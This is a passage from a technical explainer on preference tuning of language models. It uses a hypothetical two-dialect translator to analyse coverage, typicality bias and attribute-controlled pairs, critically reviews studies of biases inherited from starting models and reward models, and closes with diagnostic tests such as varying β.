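At 5%, a large dataset still contains enough pairs that contrast the two dialects, in principle. But the two samples in a pair usually also differ in accuracy, fluency and length, which affects the choice too. A model that has seen little of dialect B may write it badly. Readers would then often pick the translation in A because it was better, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score B lower even when it is well written.

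The problem is much worse for sentences with several dialect choices. If a sentence has five independent choices, each with a 5% chance of being B, only about one pair in two million contains an all-A translation and an all-B one, while 35% of pairs contain an all-A translation and a mixture. Readers who like B but dislike mixtures would mostly choose all-A, and their labels would teach the policy to avoid B words. Assuming that the choices are independent again exaggerates the effect.

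Larger candidate sets help a little. When B's share is 5%, four samples include at least one B translation 18.5% of the time, and the developer needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of at least one. When B's share is 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, but this may not be enough for a heavily tuned model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should come up equally often. More than 94% of independent calls produced the same option, so at least 88% of pairs would be identical. On some prompts, the odds in favour of one option were more than 1.2 million to one (a lead of 14 on the natural-log scale). Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

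### Candidate sets that are too alike

The best evidence on real candidate sets comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a Meta survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. The researchers had selected the other three to vary in values, usually on one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. The first scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

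People within each country differed widely on both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge placed each answer on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The 41% figure excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, which happened from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, so it overstates how dissatisfied people were with the default. The candidate sets were still clearly narrow. Four independent samples from a model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same on every prompt, 15% would correspond to about 4% of single answers, close to the translator's 5%. Raising the temperature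 did not consistently widen the range of values.

To find out whether this prevents learning, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tuned two Llama models on prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset. They replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value, for instance the more traditional answer. This simulates raters who know exactly what they want. The candidates came from one of three sources:

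- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B;
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models;
- sets of four that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together when asked for "four responses that represent diverse values".

The researchers call the third method negatively correlated sampling because including an answer of one kind makes another of that kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The table shows how often the judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT and DPO over the original. A result of 50% means no change.

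| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, varied samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

With ordinary samples, tuning toward traditional values had no effect, although the judge's preferences were perfectly consistent. Tuning toward secular-rational values barely worked either, even though the models already lean that way, because a feature present in 95% of samples produces pairs that differ in it just as rarely as one present in 5%. Using responses from 21 models helped only modestly, so adding other models' responses does not solve the problem if those models share the same defaults.

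Each DPO run followed SFT on the chosen responses, so varying the candidates changed DPO's starting point, and presumably its reference model, as well as the comparisons. SFT alone took the win rate for traditional values to 70%. In many runs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the researchers also used a weaker KL penalty with the varied data. But for traditional values, the 8-billion-parameter model had the same penalty, 0.1, with both kinds of sample from Llama, and its win rate still rose from 51% to 83%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, and it agreed with hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time, but these limitations apply equally to all three sources.

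Zhang, Milli and colleagues used varied sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. Most earlier datasets have one judgement per prompt. But all the candidate responses come from Llama-3.3-70B, which was prompted to give responses with diverse values, so a habit unrelated to values, such as a default dialect or frequent bullet points, could appear in all four.

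### What the data must cover

Theorists discuss this problem in terms of coverage, which measures how much probability the source of the data gives to the responses that a good policy would write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare what DPO and RLHF need when the reference model writes the responses. DPO needs global coverage, which means that some constant $C$ satisfies

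$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. A policy could put all its probability on any single response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. To include the all-B translation with five dialect choices, $C$ would have to be at least 3.2 million. The guaranteed limit on DPO's error grows in proportion to $C$, so a guarantee with a constant that large is of little use.

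Without global coverage, DPO can move probability to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the implicit reward closely matches the true reward on the reference model's responses.

RLHF avoids this failure by sampling from the policy during training and computing the KL penalty on those samples. It needs only local coverage, which means the same inequality must hold only for policies whose divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. Halving $\beta$ to move the policy away from a default therefore doubles this limit, so the data must cover policies further from the reference model.

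Fresh samples solve only part of the problem, because ordinary RLHF scores them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons. If those comparisons rarely pair B with A, the reward model has little basis for scoring a B translation when the policy writes one. The guarantee also concerns how close the policy comes to the KL-penalised optimum, which depends on the reference model.

Song and colleagues also propose HyPO, a hybrid method that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 51% with HyPO and 44% with DPO, and its divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. The penalty limits drift into responses that nobody has judged, but it also pulls the policy back toward the reference model's defaults.

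Collecting new labels for the fresh samples helps more. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure in which the current policy writes each batch of pairs, an annotator labels them and DPO updates the policy. Each improvement makes the next batch more informative. If one round raised B's share from 5% to 22%, the share of contrasting pairs would rise from 9.5% to 34%. Under their assumptions, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision, whereas it grows with the square of the precision when all samples come from the starting model.

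This result holds only when each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on the starting model's coverage. Suppose B makes up 0.01% of samples and a batch has 500 pairs. The batch then has a 90% chance of containing no B, which would leave the update with no direct evidence in favour of B. The next batch will probably lack B too. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, no learner that starts from such a skewed model can avoid this problem, whether or not it draws fresh samples.

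A model can sometimes generalise from its data to better responses that the data don't include. In an example from Song and colleagues, a simple policy learns to favour the best of three responses without seeing it in the data, because that response has more of the quality that distinguished the winners from the losers. Similarly, if readers preferred translations with a single B word, a translator could learn that a translation entirely in B would be better still. If readers disliked the mixtures, it would learn the opposite.

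A language model's coverage can get worse while its overall fit to the training distribution improves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Coverage Principle* when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. They also prove that coverage, not average fit, determines whether drawing many samples and keeping the best one will succeed. A developer who picks the SFT checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may therefore pick one that writes dialect B less often than an earlier checkpoint did.

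### Do raters prefer what the model already finds likely?

So far the arithmetic has treated people's preferences as independent of the reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they are not. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text and to judge it more truthful. A pretrained model also gives familiar text a high probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias, and model it as

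$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+t\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $t$ is the strength of the bias. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+t/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The bias raises the reference model's probability ratio between two equally useful responses to the power $1+t/\beta$, whereas tuning without the bias would leave that ratio unchanged at every β. If $t$ is half of β, odds of 19 to 1 become 83 to 1. Lowering β is the usual way to weaken the reference model's influence, but with the bias it would strengthen that model's defaults wherever the alternatives are equally useful.

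To estimate $t$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, with $t$ estimated at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM-4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in log-probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

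These estimates have a much smaller effect in the formula than they appear to, because they refer to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. With an exponent of 1.06, odds of 19 to 1 become only about 22 to 1.

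The effect on the translator's readers would depend on the number of dialect choices. If the same coefficient applied to a 20-token sentence, an underlying 70% preference for B would show up in the labels as 68% with one dialect choice and 61% with five.

Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, tone and completeness, which affect helpfulness, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability. The evidence from other datasets has the same weakness. Across four datasets and five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This percentage is the base model's ranking accuracy, and a figure slightly above chance could mean that raters like familiar text or that the model has learned something about good text. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.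 The rates were lowest, at 51.6% to 56.4%, on OpenAI's summaries, which people rated.

If the bias is real, a developer cannot cleanly separate the reference model's habits from human preferences, because the labels already favour some of those habits. Even a reference-free method would learn them from the data. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help either, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The same paper reports that some tuned models vary more than the people they should resemble, and that in some model families the largest loss of diversity comes during SFT, before anyone compares responses.

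### Pairs that differ in one chosen attribute

A developer who knows which feature matters can build comparisons around it rather than wait for it to appear in random samples. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, choosing the comparisons by design removes the dependence on the starting model's coverage and allows training to converge in two rounds. For translation, the simplest design is to write two versions of a sentence that differ only in that feature. Every pair then differs in the feature, compared with 9.5% of pairs under random sampling. The reference log-ratio also stays small because the two versions share most of their words.

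Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues tested such pairs for formality and grammatical gender in *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (2026). An instruction specifies which version the model should write, and the matching translation becomes the preferred response. They fine-tuned each model on example translations, then applied CPO, a reference-free method that also rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred translation. The table gives results for the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB. Each cell shows the share of classifiable translations with the requested attribute, followed by an automatic quality score between 0 and 1.

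| Test set | Before CPO | Pairs differing only in the attribute | Pairs also differing in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA-MT (formality) | 96.6%, 0.683 | 99.2%, 0.667 | 97.9%, 0.712 |
| MT-GenEval (gender) | 94.0%, 0.578 | 95.9%, 0.562 | 95.3%, 0.625 |
| PREF-FAME-MT (formality) | 84.1%, 0.785 | 90.2%, 0.748 | 85.0%, 0.785 |

The single-attribute pairs improved control but lowered quality on all three sets. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to the pairs. The two translations in each pair are equally good, so comparing them does not discourage the model from becoming less fluent or accurate.

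As a remedy, they had Claude 3 Sonnet write several translations with the requested attribute and kept the one with the highest automatic quality score, provided it beat the rejected translation. This largely restored quality, but on PREF-FAME-MT it also removed most of the gain in control. The quality scores in the table come from the same metric used to select the new translations, so they probably overstate the recovery. BLEU, which was not used in the selection, recovered less and remains slightly below its starting value on both formality sets.

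The trade-off was weaker in larger models. With single-attribute pairs, Qwen3-8B hardly changed on either measure, and EuroLLM-9B gained 1.4 points of control on PREF-FAME-MT with no clear loss of quality. The researchers suggest that greater capacity protects these models. They also trained only a small set of added weights in each model, which would limit both the gain in control and the loss of quality.

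It is hard to write a pair that differs in only one attribute. One of the paper's examples of a formality contrast in Portuguese uses two ways to say "live", *em directo* and *ao vivo*. The first is typical of European Portuguese and the second of Brazilian, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn a dialect along with a level of formality. Using another model to write the pairs can also pass on that model's weaknesses. Claude was worse at translating to or from Hindi, so fewer of its translations passed the quality check, and the results there were worse.

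These pairs teach a model to follow an instruction, and the instruction alone determines the label. The dialect pairs in *DiaLLM* also had labels fixed in advance. Neither dataset shows which version people would choose when the prompt doesn't specify one. To find out, a developer has to show readers the contrasting versions and record how many choose each.

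## Defects that persist from the starting model after tuning

Faults other than a default dialect also survive preference tuning, and tuning sometimes makes them worse. Researchers have traced several from a starting model into its tuned versions: hostile text about gender-diverse people, prejudice against speakers of African American English, and errors in classifying software flaws. Reward models can also inherit the leanings of the language models they are built from, and removing the KL penalty does not correct those leanings.

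### A classifier of software flaws

In *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026) used no human raters to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to name the security flaw in a Python function. The answers came from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that arranges types of flaw in a hierarchy. The penalty for a wrong answer increased with its distance from the right one in that hierarchy, and the reward for GRPO was one minus the penalty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

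One study ran GRPO on both an original model and an SFT version of it trained on explanations written by a larger model. Both runs used the same 121 training functions, eight samples per prompt, β = 0.04 and two passes through the data. On 342 test functions from another dataset, the original model's total penalty was 753.2 before training. GRPO reduced it to 690.6 when it started from the original model, but the run that started from the SFT model ended at 1450.5. With 499 training functions, the penalty was 614.1 starting from the original model and 1377.8 starting from the SFT model.

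Adnan and colleagues blame the KL penalty. They say that the SFT model was biased toward one class, CWE-89 (SQL injection), and that the penalty kept the policy close to this bias even though the reward was correct. But the two runs also started from different weights, which could explain the result equally well. GRPO also used very little data and a learning rate 40 times lower than SFT's, so it may not have moved the model far.

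The anchor was also weak, as it was in *DiaLLM*. At β = 0.04, a reward one standard deviation higher would multiply a response's odds by roughly $e^{25}$ at the exact optimum. Halving β in runs from the original model reduced the test penalty by only 4% to 5%. The researchers didn't vary β in runs from the SFT model, where doing so would have been more informative.

A third possible explanation is that the sampled responses varied too little. This implementation of GRPO skipped any prompt whose eight responses all scored the same. If SFT had made the model give the same class almost every time, the model would have learned nothing from many prompts.

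A bias toward CWE-89 may not have been the fault. That class makes up 54% of the test set, so a model that overused it would be right more than half the time. Two of the other three classes also cover injection, so confusing them with CWE-89 should lower the score relatively little. Adnan and colleagues don't break down the SFT model's answers by class. They also don't report its score before GRPO, so one can't tell whether GRPO improved a bad model slightly or made it worse. Each result comes from a single training run.

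The choice of starting model mattered, since the gap was more than twofold with both training sets. To test the effect of the reference model, the researchers could have started from the SFT weights and used the original model as the reference. They used a similar setup elsewhere, keeping the original model as the reference when they continued a run from an already tuned checkpoint.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides further evidence that a tuned model can resemble its starting model for reasons other than the KL anchor. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. DPO preserved more of the starting model's specialist knowledge than SFT did, and the researchers suspected that DPO's built-in KL anchor was responsible. When they added an explicit KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to SFT, the knowledge score changed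 by at most 0.015, whereas DPO's advantage was between 0.09 and 0.12. The experiment concerns useful knowledge, and a penalty might act differently on a defect.

### Hostile text about gender-diverse people

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, examined how models write about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They compared four versions of each of four pretrained models: the pretrained model, the model after SFT, after DPO without SFT, and after both. Every DPO run used β = 0.1 and the same three preference datasets, which were meant to make models helpful and harmless.

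The researchers had each version continue 90,000 openings, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", five times each. An automatic classifier labelled the attitude of each continuation toward the person. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for gender-diverse people minus the percentage for men and women described in binary terms.

| Model | Pretrained | SFT | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
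|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO without SFT narrowed the gap in both Pythia models. The change in Llama 7B was well within the margin of error, although Ovalle and colleagues count it as an improvement. The gap more than doubled in Llama 13B. After SFT, DPO widened the gap by about three points in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B and left it roughly unchanged in the other two models.

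For Llama 13B, the final model's gap is 9.2 points larger than the pretrained model's, and SFT accounts for 8.4 of those points. SFT introduced the fault, and DPO then failed to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which, because preference labels were unreliable, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation also blocked the correction of errors inherited from SFT.

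Pythia 6.9B is the most informative case. DPO lowered its gap by 3.4 points when training started from the pretrained model, but raised it by 3.0 points when training started from the SFT model. Both runs used the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The KL penalty can't fully explain it either, because it can hold a policy near the SFT model's level but can't push it past that level. Something in the preference data must have favoured more negative text, at least for a model that had already been through SFT.

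Ovalle and colleagues looked for a cause in the data. One of the three datasets comes from Reddit and contains 1,043 examples that mention gender-diverse people, including arguments about transgender athletes. Anthropic's dataset has 250 such examples, some of which contain insults or sexual material meant to teach the model to refuse. The researchers suggest that a model first trained only on the preferred responses may learn to reproduce hostile material, because this stage leaves out the rejected responses that would provide contrast. They suggest that DPO then strengthens this tendency. They didn't test the explanation by removing the examples, and they leave separating data effects from inherited bias to future work.

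The classifier measures something broader than hostility, and can count a sympathetic story about discrimination as negative. For example, one continuation by Llama 13B after DPO describes a bigender person who is afraid of being fired if her bosses find out. The probability of negative text for this opening rose from 5% to over 90%. When the researchers read continuations that had shifted sharply from neutral to negative, the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual content, in proportions that varied widely between models. Part of the gap may therefore reflect gloomier stories, though the people they describe could still find them unwelcome.

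A second test compared the implicit rewards of stigmatising sentences in 15,600 pairs. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one named a gender-diverse group and the other a binary one. Without bias, each version would have the higher reward in half the pairs. The version about gender-diverse people had the higher reward in 51% of pairs for Pythia 2.8B after SFT and DPO, 92% for Llama 13B after the same training, and between those figures for the other six DPO models.

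A bias that DPO left unchanged cancels out of the implicit reward, so scores above 50% mean that DPO moved the policy further toward the stigmatising sentences about gender-diverse people, relative to the same sentences about others. But because all the sentences were stigmatising, a policy that had become more likely to write "transgender" in any context would also score above 50%. The two tests also gave conflicting results for the Pythia models tuned without SFT, whose continuations became less negative while their implicit rewards were higher for the versions about gender-diverse people 58% and 72% of the time.

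Ovalle and colleagues then checked whether the reference model's preference between the two versions in a pair predicted which one the implicit reward favoured. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.21 for the Llama models and between −0.37 and −0.01 for Pythia. They interpret the positive correlations as inherited bias and the negative ones as correction or a lack of transfer. Even the highest Llama correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variance. A positive correlation also indicates amplification more than retention, for the reason just given. The negative correlations may be partly an artefact, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability tends to produce a negative correlation with it.

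Removing bias from the preference data would still leave the reference model's own bias in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) studies a version of DPO that estimates the raters' shared bias toward an attribute and keeps it out of the policy. In theory, the policy then shows the attribute as often as the reference model does. In one test, the attribute was signing a response with a woman's name, which an 8-billion-parameter reference model did 46.5% of the time and the corrected policy did 49% of the time. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the tilt persists, because 49% is closer to an even split than to the reference model's rate. Every run also started from the reference model, so the anchor's effect again can't be separated from that of the starting weights.

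### Covert bias against speakers of African American English

A model may avoid saying anything derogatory about Black people and still judge people by their dialect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference tuning reduces this covert bias. They inserted tweets in African American English or standard American English into prompts such as "A person who says … is" and measured the probability of words such as "lazy" or "brilliant" coming next. A word's association score is the log of the ratio between its probabilities after the two dialects, and is positive when the word is more probable after African American English. They scored occupations the same way.

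They tuned Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO, ORPO and RLOO (a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty). They also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, which had far more post-training. In the table, each gap is the average score for unfavourable traits minus that for favourable ones, or for low-prestige jobs minus that for high-prestige ones. A larger gap means a more prejudiced pattern.

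| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Trait gap | Job gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the biases only slightly, because plots of the scores kept the same general shape. The averages suggest that DPO made the biases worse, more than doubling the trait gap and quadrupling the job gap. Llama 3 Instruct links unfavourable traits to African American English much less than the base model does. But it links nearly all traits to that dialect less, including favourable ones, so the gap between the two kinds of trait didn't shrink. The averages have no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be noise.

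ORPO's loss contains no reference model, yet the bias survived and the trait gap roughly doubled. This bias can therefore persist without a reference model in the loss. The comparison can't show whether a reference model makes the bias better or worse, because ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's and RLOO's was one-sixteenth of DPO's. ORPO and RLOO also barely raised the average score of the model's responses on one reward model, if at all, and lowered it on another. Training that hardly improves its target behaviour is unlikely to change an untargeted bias.

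The preference data probably matter more. Anthropic's comparisons concern helpfulness and harm, and presumably very few reveal a judgement about someone's dialect. Barnhart and colleagues translated the data into African American English, but both responses in a pair were then in that dialect, so choosing between them gave no information about attitudes to its speakers. Training on the translated data strengthened the association between traits in general and African American English, but the overall pattern remained. Training for three epochs, or on two other preference datasets, didn't remove the pattern either.

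They also report that SFT before DPO "calcifies" the biases. In one set of measurements, DPO changed the average trait score by 0.18 without SFT and by 0.05 after SFT on 100,000 general instructions. If the effect is real, the SFT model's weights or its role as the anchor could cause it. But the DPO run after SFT also used a different optimiser and twice the batch size, so it made about half as many updates. Mistral 7B's biases moved less than Llama's, but DPO did not improve Mistral's reward scores, so the model may have learned little.

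The study trained only small sets of added weights, and training all the weights might change the biases more. The tweets are also very different from most conversations with an assistant. The study is useful as evidence about inherited defects mainly because it measured bias in the same model before and after tuning, which most of the dialect studies of finished models did not do.

### Reward models that inherit a base model's values

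Developers usually start a reward model from a language model's weights, so the language model's leanings can affect the reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

The researchers had reward models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They classified the answers with a psychological dictionary of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst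 thing in the world. On average, Gemma's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The reward models' different developers and training data are unlikely to explain these differences. The same pattern appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models give to these words, even after pretraining alone. It also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical preference data and settings.

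The gap between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma was widest early in training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may have preserved its values too.

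Reward models trained on the same preference data gave different scores, so the data didn't fully determine them. At least one model must have departed from the raters' preferences, although the comparison doesn't show which. The test is narrow, because preference datasets contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world. The data may therefore have little effect on the scores for such answers, which would then depend on the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences will carry over to policies tuned on these rewards, but they didn't tune any.

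The translation example shows how much such an error could matter. At β = 0.1, the best possible policy uses dialect B 99.6% of the time if the reward model reproduces the readers' 70% preference for it. If an inherited leaning reduces the apparent preference to 60%, B's share falls to 75%. At an apparent preference of 50%, B's share stays at the reference model's 5%, whatever the value of β. Removing the KL penalty wouldn't correct the reward model. Christian and colleagues likewise say that work on regularisation addresses only half the problem.

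A base model's values also persist through DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each of the eight runs followed SFT on the preferred responses. The models then chose what someone would say about a friend's bad cake or poem. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on giving accurate information, being kind, and appearing honest or kind.

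Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, with either dataset and either method. As expected, both models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback than after training on Anthropic's data, but the difference between the models remained. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. Training lasted only one epoch, though, and longer training might have removed the difference.

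PPO did remove one difference between Qwen and Llama, in the estimated balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project. On a scale where 1 is pure honesty, Qwen was close to 1 after DPO and Llama was more balanced, but all four PPO runs ended at about 0.7. These runs used the same reward model, which may have moved both models toward a common value by passing on its own bias.

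### Retained, amplified or reduced

The table sorts the cases by what happened to the defect or bias and lists the parts of training that could have carried it over.

| Case | Outcome | Possible route from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, GRPO after SFT | Poor performance persisted; the change during GRPO is unknown | Anchor, starting weights or samples |
| Gender-diverse people, DPO without SFT | Reduced in two models, retained in one, amplified in one | Anchor or starting weights, where retained |
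| Gender-diverse people, DPO after SFT | Retained in two models, amplified in two | Anchor or starting weights, for the retained part |
| African American English, ORPO | Retained; trait gap amplified | Starting weights |
| African American English, DPO | Amplified | Anchor or starting weights, for the retained part |
| Agency and communion in reward models | Reduced with more data, but often not removed | The reward model's starting weights |
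| Honesty and kindness, DPO and PPO | Mostly retained | Anchor or starting weights |

The starting weights are a possible route in every row, so the anchor is never the only candidate. In the ORPO row, the starting weights are the only one of the reference model's three roles that remains. The DPO runs on gender-diverse people and African American English used preference data from other models and from people, which rules out the third role, writing the responses.

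A fault that grows during tuning needs a different explanation from one that only persists. Neither the anchor nor the starting weights push a policy beyond the reference model's level of bias, so the preference data, the reward or a side effect of the updates must have made the fault worse. The starting model can still influence the direction of the change, as it did for Pythia 6.9B, because the same update affects different weights differently.

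## Tests that separate the reference model's influence from human preferences

If a tuned translator writes in dialect A, the cause may be its readers' preferences, its reference model's tendencies or a side effect of training. Six tests can narrow down the cause. Two of them, counting features and sorting preference pairs, need only models and data that the developer already has. Three others, varying β, swapping components and training on random feedback, usually need new training runs. The sixth needs new human judgements of pairs that differ in one feature.

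### Count the feature at each stage

To count a feature, a developer needs an automatic detector, such as a dialect classifier that native speakers have checked, and a few hundred prompts. The developer compares how often the feature appears in the reference model's and the tuned model's answers to the same prompts. In the preference data, the developer counts the feature separately in the chosen and rejected responses. The most useful figure is how often the response with the feature was chosen in pairs where only one response has it.

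Suppose the hypothetical translator's reference model uses dialect B in 5% of its translations and the tuned model uses it in 6%. If B won 70% of the pairs that contrasted the dialects, the labels favoured B and something else kept the tuned model from using it more often. If B won 30%, the labels are enough to explain the tuned model's default to the other dialect. If the reference model had used B 40% of the time and the tuned model still used it 6% of the time, tuning would have created most of that default.

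*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These figures can mislead because features occur together. For example, a response full of jargon may also be more thorough. In pairs written so that the feature was the main difference, people liked jargon less than the original data suggest and liked lists more.

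A feature with a high win rate also won't necessarily become more common. In the real annotators' data used in *BA-DPO*, much longer responses won about 73% of the pairs with a large length difference, and responses with Markdown won about 73% of the pairs where only one response used it. DPO then lengthened a small Qwen model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the margin of error. The reference model already used Markdown in most answers, so the KL penalty is unlikely to have prevented a larger increase.

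### Sort preference pairs by the reference log-ratio

Sorting shows whether the policy's mistakes are old or new. It needs held-out pairs on which several raters agree, and the probability that each model gives to both responses. The developer groups the pairs by their reference log-ratio, then checks how often the policy and its implicit reward favour the preferred response in each group. The possible errors have different meanings:

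| Reference model's ranking | Policy's ranking | Implicit reward favours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Preferred response | Tuning moved the policy the right way, but not far enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rejected response | Tuning made the inherited error worse |
| Right | Wrong | Rejected response | Tuning introduced the error |

The policy usually starts with all of the reference model's errors, so finding that its errors cluster where the reference model was wrong proves little on its own. Comparing the shares of small and large errors that tuning corrects is more informative. If tuning corrects most small errors but few large ones, the reference model's starting odds probably matter. If it corrects few errors of any size, unreliable labels or too little training is a more likely explanation.

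Wrong labels and long preferred responses can also produce a high reference log-ratio, so the comparison works best with reliable labels and responses of similar length. Even then, it can't separate the anchor's effect from that of the starting weights, since the same reference probabilities describe both.

A related measurement in *BA-DPO* detects what the policy learned from the labels. It compares the implicit reward's accuracy on two sets of held-out pairs, subtracting its accuracy on pairs that match in a feature from its accuracy on pairs that differ in it. For example, a policy that has learned the raters' preference for length predicts their choices better when the lengths differ. A preference that the policy merely kept from its reference model doesn't produce this difference in accuracy.

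After DPO, the gap for length was 13 percentage points in the small Qwen model and 9 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For Markdown it was about 7 points in both, although neither model used Markdown measurably more often, so counting Markdown in the output would have missed this influence. A variant of DPO that penalises length removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens, but it made the length gap negative, meaning the policy had learned to give length less weight than the raters did.

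### Vary β

To test the KL penalty, a developer trains several policies that differ only in β and measures the feature in each one's output. Taking logarithms of the odds rule shows what to expect:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

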